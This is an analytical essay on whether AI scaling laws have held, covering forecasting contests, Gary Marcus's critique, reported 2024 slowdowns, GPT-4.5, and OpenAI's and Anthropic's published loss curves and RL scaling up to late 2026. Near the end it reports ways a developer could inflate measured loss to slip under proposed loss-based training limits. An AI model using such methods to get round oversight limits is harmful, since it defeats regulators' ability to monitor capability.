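| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | about 68% |
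| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Recognising images altered to fool the network | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

On MATH and MMLU, the results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express, but that explains only part of the error. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected group that had no such limit, and it gave about a 75 percent chance that MATH scores in 2026 would be lower than the score models reached in 2022. Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind forecasts were too optimistic.

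The record on MATH had stood at about 7 percent until Google's Minerva reached 50.3 percent. Google announced Minerva on the day the forecasts came due, and had it done so a day later, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Minerva was also not a pure test of scale, because Google had trained a large language model further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and assessed them in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023). The forecasts were very good. The results, 69.6 percent on MATH and GPT-4's 86.4 percent on MMLU, fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. He had also estimated how much each possible source of improvement would add. For MATH, he had expected a bigger model alone to add about 6 points, and he later credited training on step-by-step solutions with about 8. On MMLU, most of the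 gain came from scaling up. So even in these years, the contribution of scale varied a great deal from one test to another.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with 169 superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) and subject experts. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute later published the probabilities that participants had given to the actual outcomes.

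| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The AI experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80 percent. The best score before 2025 was 94.8 percent, according to a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

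The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they greatly overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making cheap hydrogen. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. This is limited support for extrapolating trends, because the algorithm did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. An algorithm that assumed no change also beat the individual forecasters.

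Neither contest shows that a scaling curve would have predicted these scores, because a loss curve does not predict MATH scores. In 2021, forecasters also had few MATH results to extrapolate from. A commenter on Steinhardt's first post suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on earlier tests after their release. Scores on LAMBADA, for example, rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. This different kind of extrapolation would have justified a much wider forecast.

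### Marcus's wall

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the best-known case against scaling, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in Nautilus in March 2022. Some of the essay's claims held up much better than others.

Marcus wrote that scaling laws are not universal laws like gravity but "mere observations" that might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had. He was right, and Kaplan and colleagues had already said that their line must flatten. But his warning was of little use because he didn't say when the trend would end, and a year later GPT-4's loss was on the predicted curve.

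Marcus also suggested that scaling might already be reaching its limits, since it had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. His claim held up poorly for reasoning and common sense. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, scores rose from 57 to 92 percent on school mathematics problems and from 85.5 to 95.3 percent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday events. The mathematics gain is less impressive because OpenAI had put some of that test's practice problems into GPT-4's training data. Marcus was closer to right about truthfulness and toxicity. GPT-4 still made up facts, and OpenAI credited improvements in factuality to training done after pretraining. Ganguli and colleagues, who expected scaling to continue, agreed that toxicity can grow along with useful abilities.

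Marcus's deeper objection was that predicting words is not comprehension. Nobody could test this claim, because Marcus proposed no test for comprehension in the essay and distrusted the existing ones. In one example, someone absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continues the story with the person drinking it and dying. This failure comes from a single model, so it can't show whether larger ones would make the same mistake.

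Marcus's examples from outside language concerned different questions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and Marcus correctly pointed out that it had not replaced any. Hinton's dated forecast failed, but it was not a scaling law. Marcus also warned that the money spent on driverless cars might be wasted if scaling didn't make them safe. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, though it is hard to tell from their success how much scale contributed.

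Finally, Marcus argued that AI would need to manipulate symbols, as ordinary software does, and pointed to a 2021 competition in which a purely symbolic program beat the best neural networks at the video game NetHack. GPT-4 made large gains without any such component. But when researchers let it write and run programs, its MATH score reached 84.3 percent, compared with the record of 69.6 percent without running programs. A language model that uses a conventional program for its calculations is quite close to the hybrid that Marcus recommended.

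He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. That was certainly part of its argument, and nothing by 2023 had refuted it. But the essay also suggested that the wall was already close, which proved wrong.

On broad capability, results through 2023 supported the extrapolators over both the sceptics and most outside forecasters. It is much less certain that scale was the cause, because developers improved their data and methods at the same time and OpenAI did not disclose what had changed in GPT-4. But GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after its training on human feedback, which suggests that its ability on them came from pretraining.

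### The claim about general intelligence

Amodei told Patel that he had not been "prescient" about how the models would develop. When he first saw GPT-3, he thought it had largely grasped the essence of language. He expected further scaling to work, but wondered whether it would be more efficient to give a model of that size as much reinforcement learning as pretraining. Pretraining larger models kept bringing gains for longer than he had expected. He was also surprised that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs, since he estimated that Python made up at most 1 percent of its training text and nobody had tried to include it.

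He also admitted that he had been wrong about intelligence. Ten years earlier, he would have expected AI to move quickly from the level of a dull person to Einstein's, reasoning that the two are close together on any wide scale of intelligence. Instead, models reached human level at different times for different skills, and the range of human ability turned out to be broad.

GPT-4's exam results showed uneven abilities. It scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the 10th, and above the 99th in a biology olympiad's semifinal, but below the 5th in competitive programming. On the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for school students, it scored 30 out of 150, the average score from random guessing, while GPT-3.5 had scored 36. OpenAI also noted that GPT-4 did not learn from experience.

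GPT-4 was therefore not a general intelligence in the sense the scaling hypothesis requires, but the hypothesis did not predict one by 2023. A more modest view predicted much the same results. On this view, scaling would raise test scores for several more orders of magnitude and then stop short of general intelligence. Suppose someone in 2019 thought the scaling hypothesis, this modest view and the view that scaling was already nearly exhausted were equally likely. By 2023 they could have nearly ruled out the third, raising their probability for the scaling hypothesis from one in three to about one in two. They would have needed results from larger models to decide between the remaining two.

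Amodei thought scaling was unlikely to hit a wall. He said that if a much bigger model in 2024 "just wasn't any better" and no change of architecture helped, he would blame the training objective. Training a model to predict the next word might reward it mainly for common words and too little for the rare ones that matter most, for example in advanced programming.

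## Have the returns to pretraining fallen since 2024?

GPT-4's final loss was almost exactly what OpenAI had predicted. Its successor took nearly two years, and by November 2024 several news organisations were reporting that new models had disappointed the companies building them. Many readers concluded that scaling had hit a wall, which could mean three different things. A larger training run may have missed the loss that the scaling law predicted. The law may have held, but with each further gain costing more than it was worth. Or the companies may have stopped enlarging their pretraining runs, in which case nobody was testing the law. Only the first would show that the extrapolators had been wrong about loss, and nobody has published the measurement needed to establish it.

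### The disappointing models of 2024

On 9 November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some OpenAI employees thought it was not reliably better at tasks such as coding. But the same article reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that Orion matched GPT-4 after only a fifth of its training.

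Two days later, Reuters reported delays and poor results at several laboratories. It said a training run could cost tens of millions of dollars and fail because of faulty hardware, and researchers might wait months to learn how good the model was. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that spring to found Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. On 13 November, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's Orion had done badly on coding questions unlike those in its training, that a new version of Gemini had fallen short of Google's hopes, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor by less than its size and cost warranted.

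The reporters relied largely on unnamed sources and gave no loss figures. Those sources compared the new models with what the companies had hoped for or paid. A model can have exactly the predicted loss and still disappoint someone who expected a model with that loss to write better code. The articles are therefore fair evidence that gains had become expensive, but weak evidence that the scaling law had failed.

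Outsiders could learn little about the returns to pretraining from the fate of Claude 3.5 Opus. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that same week that Anthropic still planned to release it, but the company never did. In December the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had finished the model and it had scaled as expected, but Anthropic preferred to use it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei wrote the following month that no larger model was involved in training Sonnet. If he was right, SemiAnalysis's explanation for the missing model, the most reassuring one, was wrong, but we still don't know how well Opus had scaled.

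Sutskever gave the argument its best-known form in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, where he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that chips and clusters would keep improving but the supply of text would not keep up, because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI. Much like Amodei's comparison of scaling to a chemical reaction, his argument was that one ingredient would run short, not that the power law fails when text is plentiful.

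He also showed a chart of mammals' brain mass against their body mass on logarithmic axes. Most species lay along one straight line, which indicates a power law, while humans and their extinct relatives followed a steeper one. Sutskever, who had earlier told Amodei that models "just want to learn", took this as a precedent for finding a different kind of scaling.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. The two fits of Hoffmann's formula compared earlier imply that a run of 10^27 operations needs 137 trillion or 50 trillion tokens, so the stock would be enough for a single run of that size. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that repeating a data set up to four times worked nearly as well as having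 the same amount of new text. The shortage was real but less immediate than Sutskever made it sound. Patel and Han's estimate that better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 suggests that developers were still learning how to use the text they had.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. In a post that day, Andrej Karpathy wrote that each increase of 0.5 in OpenAI's version numbers meant roughly ten times more pretraining compute, so GPT-4.5 could show what a bigger model alone would achieve. He had been waiting two years for the comparison, and he found the model a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. Altman called it a giant, expensive model that would not crush benchmarks.

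OpenAI compared it with GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, and with o3-mini, a small model trained by RL to reason before answering. The figures are percentages.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Exam questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
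| Paid freelance programming tasks (SWE-Lancer) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

These are substantial gains over GPT-4o, especially for a model not trained in long reasoning. But RL was better value than further pretraining in early 2025. A much cheaper model easily beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, thirty times its price for GPT-4o, and announced within two months that it would withdraw the model from its API.

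In a discussion that OpenAI published in April 2025, members of the GPT-4.5 team said they had set out to build a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, meaning ten times the effective compute, and believed they had done it. They described predictable loss as a defining feature of the GPT models. One of their favourite measurements was the model's loss on OpenAI's own code, which would not appear in training text gathered from outside the company. They also said that some kinds of data, as well as compute, had begun to limit them, which supports Sutskever's diagnosis.

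OpenAI published that measurement a year and a half later. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the loss curves by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, puts GPT-4.5's loss at 0.876. GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. If Karpathy's rule is right, each model used ten times as much compute as the one before, and the first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.08 but the second by only 0.034. A straight line through GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on logarithmic axes would have put GPT-4.5 at about 0.84.

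A power law with a floor can pass through all three points. In that fit, every tenfold increase in compute removes a little under 60 percent of the loss above the floor, which is about 0.85. Someone with these private figures in February 2025 could reasonably have concluded that more pretraining would lower the loss by at most another 0.025. By November 2026 OpenAI had an internal model at 0.732, below that floor.

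So 0.85 was not the irreducible loss of that text. It may have been close to the limit of a particular recipe, just as Baidu's speech network had a limit that a larger network could pass, or the GPT-4.5 run may have gone less well than it should have. The three figures are also too rough for a serious fit. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with about twice as many entries, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, passes on the concern that the published losses may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If the new tokenizer used 3 percent fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, GPT-4.5's loss would equal 0.850 under the old one. Its gain over GPT-4 would then be 0.060 instead of 0.034, and most of the apparent slowdown would disappear.

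### Are the gains too expensive?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who first trained in computer science, argued in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that scaling has terrible returns even if the scaling laws hold. The compute exponent in Kaplan's 2020 paper implies that halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The paper's other two laws are better only by comparison, since halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times the parameters or 1,500 times the text. The paradox of the title is that AI had improved quickly anyway. Ord distinguished a trend that continues from a trend with good returns, and people who said that "scaling works" had often confused the two.

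In *The wall confronting large language models* (2025), the physical chemist Peter Coveney and the physicist Sauro Succi took a similar argument further, arguing that the small exponents make it intractable to raise language models to the reliability that science requires. For comparison, the error of a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer averages many random trials, falls with the square root of the number of trials. Cutting the error tenfold, which adds one correct digit, takes 100 times the work, and scientists consider that slow. With an exponent of 0.1, the same cut takes 10 billion times the work, and with 0.05 it takes 10^20 times.

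Coveney and Succi suspect that the exponents are small because of how networks learn. A network turns simple bell-shaped inputs into outputs with much heavier tails, where extreme values are more common, and they think the same process may let rare large errors accumulate. They add that larger data sets contain more spurious correlations merely because they are larger. They recommend seeking more insight into the structure of each problem. Their explanation is a conjecture, so their argument rests mainly on the arithmetic.

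But the arithmetic treats loss as if it were the error in a measured quantity. Much of the loss on ordinary text is irreducible, and a scientist doesn't need a model to guess whether a sentence ends in "chocolate" or "cake". A model that is often wrong can also be useful if somebody can check its work, and mathematical proofs are the clearest case. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of Pachocki's essay, an OpenAI model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. That loss is 16 percent below GPT-4's. RL accounts for some of the improvement, but the example is hard to reconcile with the view that loss must fall by a factor of ten before models can do scientific work.

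In *Three Observations* (2025), Altman gave the usual economic reply to arguments like Ord's. He agreed that intelligence grows only with the logarithm of resources, but claimed that the value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He presented this claim about value as an observation and gave no data for it.

Amodei illustrates his version with hypothetical numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent. Suppose that solving all such tasks is worth $10 billion a year. Going from 40 to 60 percent then costs an extra $90 million and brings in another $2 billion a year, an excellent investment despite the tenfold rise in cost. Going to 80 percent costs another $900 million for the same gain and still pays.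 Going from 80 to 100 percent costs another $9 billion, which would take four and a half years to recover, and the model would be long out of date by then.

Costly gains can therefore be profitable for a while, but because returns are logarithmic, the next gain eventually costs more than it is worth. Making the market ten times more valuable postpones that point by one step. Ord's calculation is right for a fixed recipe, but companies keep improving theirs, and Amodei's essay explains why they may never reach that point. He estimated that better methods were making compute about four times more productive each year. At that rate, what costs $9 billion today would cost a little over $500 million in two years. He said that companies spend the savings on stronger models because stronger models are so valuable.

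### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on 22 November 2026 as part of a proposal for shared limits on training, and wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the risk of helping competitors. The chart covers 13 models, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's codebase. Some of its points are:

| Model | Released | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
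| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Internal model | unreleased in November 2026 | 0.732 |

Raschka read the chart as proof that pretraining had not plateaued, and that has clearly been true since 2026. But complaints of a plateau had a real basis for the two and a half years after GPT-4. The loss fell by only 0.008 from GPT-4 to o3, in just over two years. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2's loss was still close to GPT-4's almost three years later, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training.

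The line on this chart could be flat even if larger runs were still working. At launch, GPT-4o cost a sixth as much as GPT-4 for input and a quarter as much for output. OpenAI had reached roughly the same loss with what was evidently a cheaper model, an improvement in pretraining that a chart of loss against date doesn't show. The reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost the same loss as GPT-4o, as one would expect if OpenAI built them on the same pretrained model or a closely related one. If so, their points don't measure the returns to a bigger run, because there was no bigger run. GPT-4.5, the only model of the period that OpenAI made much larger, has a clearly lower loss than the rest.

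Other evidence supports this. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI got more from spending on RL. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the journalist Ashlee Vance late that year that the company had put so much into reasoning that it had lost some of its "muscle" in pretraining, and had spent the previous six months rebuilding it. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited the model's improvement to better pretraining as well as better post-training, and saw "no walls in sight". Google did not publish its training losses, and Vinyals was promoting a product, but a general failure of pretraining should have affected Google too.

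In METR's analysis, Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell about seven times faster after February 2026 than before (0.156 a year against 0.022). They sensibly left OpenAI's internal model out of the fit, because the rest of the trend line is based on release dates and an unreleased model is ahead of them. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times.

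The size of the acceleration also depends on the baseline. The earlier segment combines a quick fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with a long stretch in which loss barely changed. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.23 in roughly four years, an average of 0.057 a year. The slope since February 2026 is less than three times that average. The first part of the recent fall also only brought loss back to an earlier level, since GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. The recent fall therefore looks like a fast year after a slow period, which is less alarming than a sevenfold acceleration, though it is still the fastest sustained improvement on the chart.

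### Why did the line bend?

The explanation that gets the most attention is that AI had begun to speed up AI research. If coding agents write and test ideas for pretraining, developers should find improvements faster, and each better model should help them find the next. The timing roughly fits, since these agents became much more capable during 2025 and 2026. According to overfeed.news's summary, Pachocki expects that OpenAI could see "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements as soon as 2027". The phrase attributes the acceleration to new ideas in pretraining, but it doesn't specify whether people or AI came up with them.

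gw's explanation, described earlier, is that OpenAI neglected pretraining for two years and then applied everything it had learned at once. Chen's remark about lost muscle fits this well. So does the supply of hardware. AI companies had expected the first data-centre campuses of about one gigawatt, among them a site in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI, to be ready in 2026, so a company returning to large pretraining runs would have found far more chips available than when it left off.

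The two explanations make different predictions about other companies and about the future. Help from AI agents should have reached Anthropic, a leading maker of such agents, at about the same time as OpenAI, whereas a backlog at OpenAI should have affected only OpenAI. A backlog also runs out, so gw's account will look better if OpenAI's line returns to a gentler slope in 2027 while its agents keep improving, and worse if the line stays steep or steepens further. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist makes a related objection about capability scores, that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, about a year apart, and that the coding agents of 2024 were too weak to explain the first case.

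The bend may also be partly an artefact. Ord, who had earlier accepted the scaling laws but objected to how expensive they make further gains, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart comes from the company's method of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of test text. The small sample is less of a problem than it sounds, because every model was tested on the same passages. An unusually hard passage raises all the losses together, so its effect largely cancels out of the differences between models.

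A change of tokenizer could distort the comparison more. But a new tokenizer would have to split the same code into about 19 percent more tokens to lower the loss from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 without any improvement in the model. OpenAI would then have published a misleading chart of its own most important measurement, and anyone who used its models could have counted the extra tokens. The 2024 tokenizer change also produced fewer tokens.

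The kind of text is a more plausible source of distortion, because OpenAI tests its models on code. Raschka mentions "how much code to put in the training mix" as an example of the dull work that improves pretraining. If OpenAI raised the share of code to make better coding agents, its models' loss would fall faster on code than on prose or conversation, and the chart would exaggerate the general improvement. If the test set contains code that OpenAI's own models helped to write, later models trained on similar output would also have a lower loss on it. OpenAI has not published losses on other fixed texts, such as novels, scientific papers and court judgments, which would show how much of the acceleration is confined to code.

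Measurement error is unlikely to explain all of the break in loss, because the finished models did improve in 2026. But capability indices show no matching break, so they do not confirm its size. OpenAI's chart probably reflects the company's return to large-scale pretraining with two years of unused ideas and much more hardware, plus a contribution from AI agents that nobody outside the company can yet estimate.

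### The same law, two different charts

A bend in a chart of loss against dates need not mean that the scaling law changed. Suppose Kaplan's 2020 law, with its exponent of 0.05 and no floor, applied exactly to OpenAI's code throughout. The fall in loss from 0.904 to 0.761 would then require about 31 times the effective compute. At the rate of improvement implied by Patel and Han, two years of unused advances in data and methods would supply a factor of about 3.6. The rest would come from a run with nearly nine times the compute, which is an ordinary increase between generations of models.

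A different formula works about as well. If the code's irreducible loss were 0.5 (an invented figure) and the loss above that fell with the exponent of 0.155 that Pearce and Song derived from Hoffmann's results, the same fall would require about 17 times the effective compute. Both formulas can produce the flat years and the steep one if OpenAI's effective compute stayed constant and then jumped. The chart would look much the same if the exponent had doubled, or if the law had failed in 2024 and a new architecture had replaced the old curve with a better one.

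Raschka asked for the same plot against training compute, which would narrow this down but would still mix the effects of changes in recipe and scale. The direct test is to repeat OpenAI's GPT-4 prediction with today's recipe and publish the prediction error. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably make such predictions for every expensive run, but neither has released a recent example with numbers.

### Anthropic's loss curve

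Kaplan answered OpenAI on 4 December 2026 with Anthropic's own chart, which runs from Claude 1 to three unreleased models. Anthropic's losses lie between 0.2 and 0.35, far below OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean its models are better. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own test data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

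机器之心 lists the chart's values and describes a line that turns sharply downwards in 2026. The next table gives the rate of fall in each period, calculated from those values.

| Period | Change in loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, March 2023 to June 2024 | 0.313 to 0.279 | 0.027 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, June 2024 to April 2026 | 0.279 to 0.250 | 0.016 |
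| Mythos Preview to the best internal model, April to November 2026 | 0.250 to 0.225 | 0.043 |

Loss fell about 2.7 times as fast after April 2026 as in the 22 months before, but only about 1.6 times as fast as at the start. Both figures somewhat exaggerate the speed-up, because the last row ends with an internal model while the others compare released ones. Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237, so nearly half of the fall since April appears only in the company's unreleased models. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had never stalled as much.

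This difference favours gw's explanation of OpenAI's break, because Anthropic had AI agents too and its curve bends much less. It is not decisive, since Anthropic's agents may have helped with RL more than with pretraining, or the two test texts may respond differently to the same improvement. Anthropic's curve is also flat across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were released over eight months and all have a loss of 0.279. This again suggests that they share a pretrained model rather than being three failed attempts at a better one.

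Sam McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on the same day that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used fewer than 10^26 operations, often far fewer. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25. If Karpathy's rule is right, GPT-4.5 used about ten times that amount, so most of the 2026 Claude models used at most half the compute of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year or more earlier.

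At that scale, most of the fall in Anthropic's loss must have come from better data and methods rather than more compute. Under the 2020 law, cutting the loss from 0.279 to 0.237 through compute alone would take 26 times as much. If Fable 5.2 was one of the models below 10^26 operations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then have used fewer than 4 × 10^24, under a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4, which is implausible for one of the strongest models of 2024. The exponent may be different for Anthropic's test text, but it would have to be a good deal larger for compute to explain the whole drop.

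Kaplan agrees, even though he led the 2020 paper. In the account by 机器之心, he writes that algorithmic progress has been fast enough to dominate the growth in capability, and that a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. This conflicts with Amodei's argument in an old memo that clever techniques matter very little. The two views can be partly reconciled, because Amodei also listed data quality among the things that matter, and Kaplan adds that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. Companies use it for experiments, for generating training text and for RL. But that is a claim about total spending on research, not about whether someone can predict the next model by extending a line of loss against the compute of single runs.

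The two curves show that pretraining as a whole, including changes in data and method, is still improving, so people who announced in 2024 that it was finished were wrong. But because the curves track progress by date, they do not show that the returns to pretraining compute have held up, and citing them as confirmation of the original scaling law claims too much.

Future curves may be even harder to interpret. Amodei announced in late November 2026 that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, so a flat stretch in its curve could now result from a policy decision. And if companies agreed to limits based on loss, as Pachocki proposes, they would have a reason to report higher losses. According to 机器之心, Kaplan said a developer could do this, for example, by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining,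 adding a second training objective, or leaving a mismatch between the format of the test and that of the training text. Each would raise the measured loss without necessarily weakening the finished product, and customers would not complain, because loss is not what they are buying. When OpenAI and Anthropic produced their figures up to 2026, both companies wanted loss to be as low as possible.

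## Do the curves extend to reinforcement learning and to capabilities?

OpenAI's models became much more capable between 2024 and 2025 while their pretraining loss barely changed. Extrapolating that progress required a curve for RL, which Amodei says exists. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel pointed out that pretraining had public trends across many orders of magnitude of compute, while RL had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied that Anthropic was seeing "the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training". He said other companies had published charts showing that scores in mathematics contests rise linearly with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic had found the same on a wide variety of tasks.

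### What the RL charts show

OpenAI published the best-known of these charts in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. One half plots accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, against the compute spent on RL. The other half plots accuracy against inference compute, which grows as the trained model generates more reasoning for each question.

On a chart of loss, both axes are logarithmic, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. On the o1 chart, only the compute axis is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points to the test score. A hundred times more RL compute took o1 from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, another hundredfold increase would bring it to 99 percent, and the next would bring it to 132, which is impossible. The straight line in test scores therefore has to flatten soon because scores can't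 exceed 100 percent, while a power law in loss can continue for a long time.

The two kinds of line are easier to compare if scores are converted to odds. At 33 percent, the odds of solving a problem are about one to two, and at 66 percent, about two to one. The hundredfold increase therefore quadrupled the odds, or doubled them for each tenfold increase. OpenAI's later chart for o3 goes from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase, which is a little more than a doubling for each tenfold increase. Odds that double with every tenfold increase in compute follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. The scores themselves look almost straight between 20 and 80 percent and flatten near the top. Amodei's "same scaling" is therefore defensible as a description of the curve's shape.

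There is much less evidence that scaling curves extend to reinforcement learning than that they hold for pretraining. OpenAI published RL curves only for AIME, a math exam, and at first left the numbers off the compute axis. A harder or easier set of questions would have put the same models on a different part of the curve.

A better test already existed when Patel spoke to Amodei. In October 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues published a study of RL scaling that used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They fitted an S-shaped curve,

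R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain has arrived and B sets the steepness. A curve fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours predicted the second half well. That is a real scaling law for RL, but the extrapolation was twofold, whereas OpenAI had extrapolated GPT-4's loss by a factor of at least 10,000. The ceiling also depended on the training recipe, so a developer can scale up smoothly towards a disappointing result.

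Amodei's larger hope is that RL will generalise. He told Patel that GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text, and that generalisation began with GPT-2, which was trained on pages from across the web. He expects RL to follow the same pattern as companies move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. Patel objected that a system that could learn like a human would not need practice designed to teach it Excel or a web browser. Amodei conceded that there was "a genuine puzzle" in how much more training models need than people do, but guessed it didn't matter. The straight-line trends don't show whether RL will generalise, because they were measured on the kind of task the models practised.

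### Is RL too expensive to scale?

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord accepts that the lines are straight but objects that the RL line on the o1 chart is half as steep as the inference line. Raising the score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 100 times the inference compute but 10,000 times the RL compute.

To compare RL with pretraining, Ord uses two earlier estimates, one of them from Andy Jones's board-game experiments. They imply that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so matching it would take a million times more RL compute. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before, so a millionfold increase in RL compute would give about the same gain as one generation.

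Scaling up RL was inexpensive at first because companies started with so little of it. If RL adds 1 percent to the cost of pretraining, ten times as much RL still adds only 10 percent. A chart from xAI suggests that its Grok 4, released in July 2025, already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. At that level, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. A millionfold increase would require five new data centres of 200,000 chips for each of the 200,000 chips used for Grok 4, and five years of the world's electricity.

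Ord also argues that most of the benefit of early RL came from letting models think for longer. In a comparison of two Claude models, the reasoning version made productive use of about 30 times as many tokens, and this extra thinking improved results more than the training did at a fixed length. Unlike training, which a company pays for once, the extra tokens add to the cost of every question.

Ord attributes the poor slope to RL providing very little information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, his earlier essay published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, considers tasks that take a person an hour and a half and that o3 completed about half the time. Ord guesses that one attempt uses a million output tokens. If the only training signal is whether the attempt succeeded, the model gets at most one bit of information from those million tokens.

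Readers of the later essay pointed out that if RL were always 10,000 times less informative than pretraining, the whole line would move to the right but keep its slope. The line becomes shallower only if the handicap grows during training. Ord agreed, and suggested how it might. DeepSeek found that its R1 model's answers lengthened steadily during RL, from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute buys only 10 times the steps. That alone would halve the slope, though developers could partly fix it by controlling the length of the answers.

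One reader guessed that 100 times more pretraining would be worth 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL, rather than the million times that Ord estimated. That range seems more plausible to me than Ord's figure taken alone, because his figure multiplies two rough conversion rates, so errors in them compound.

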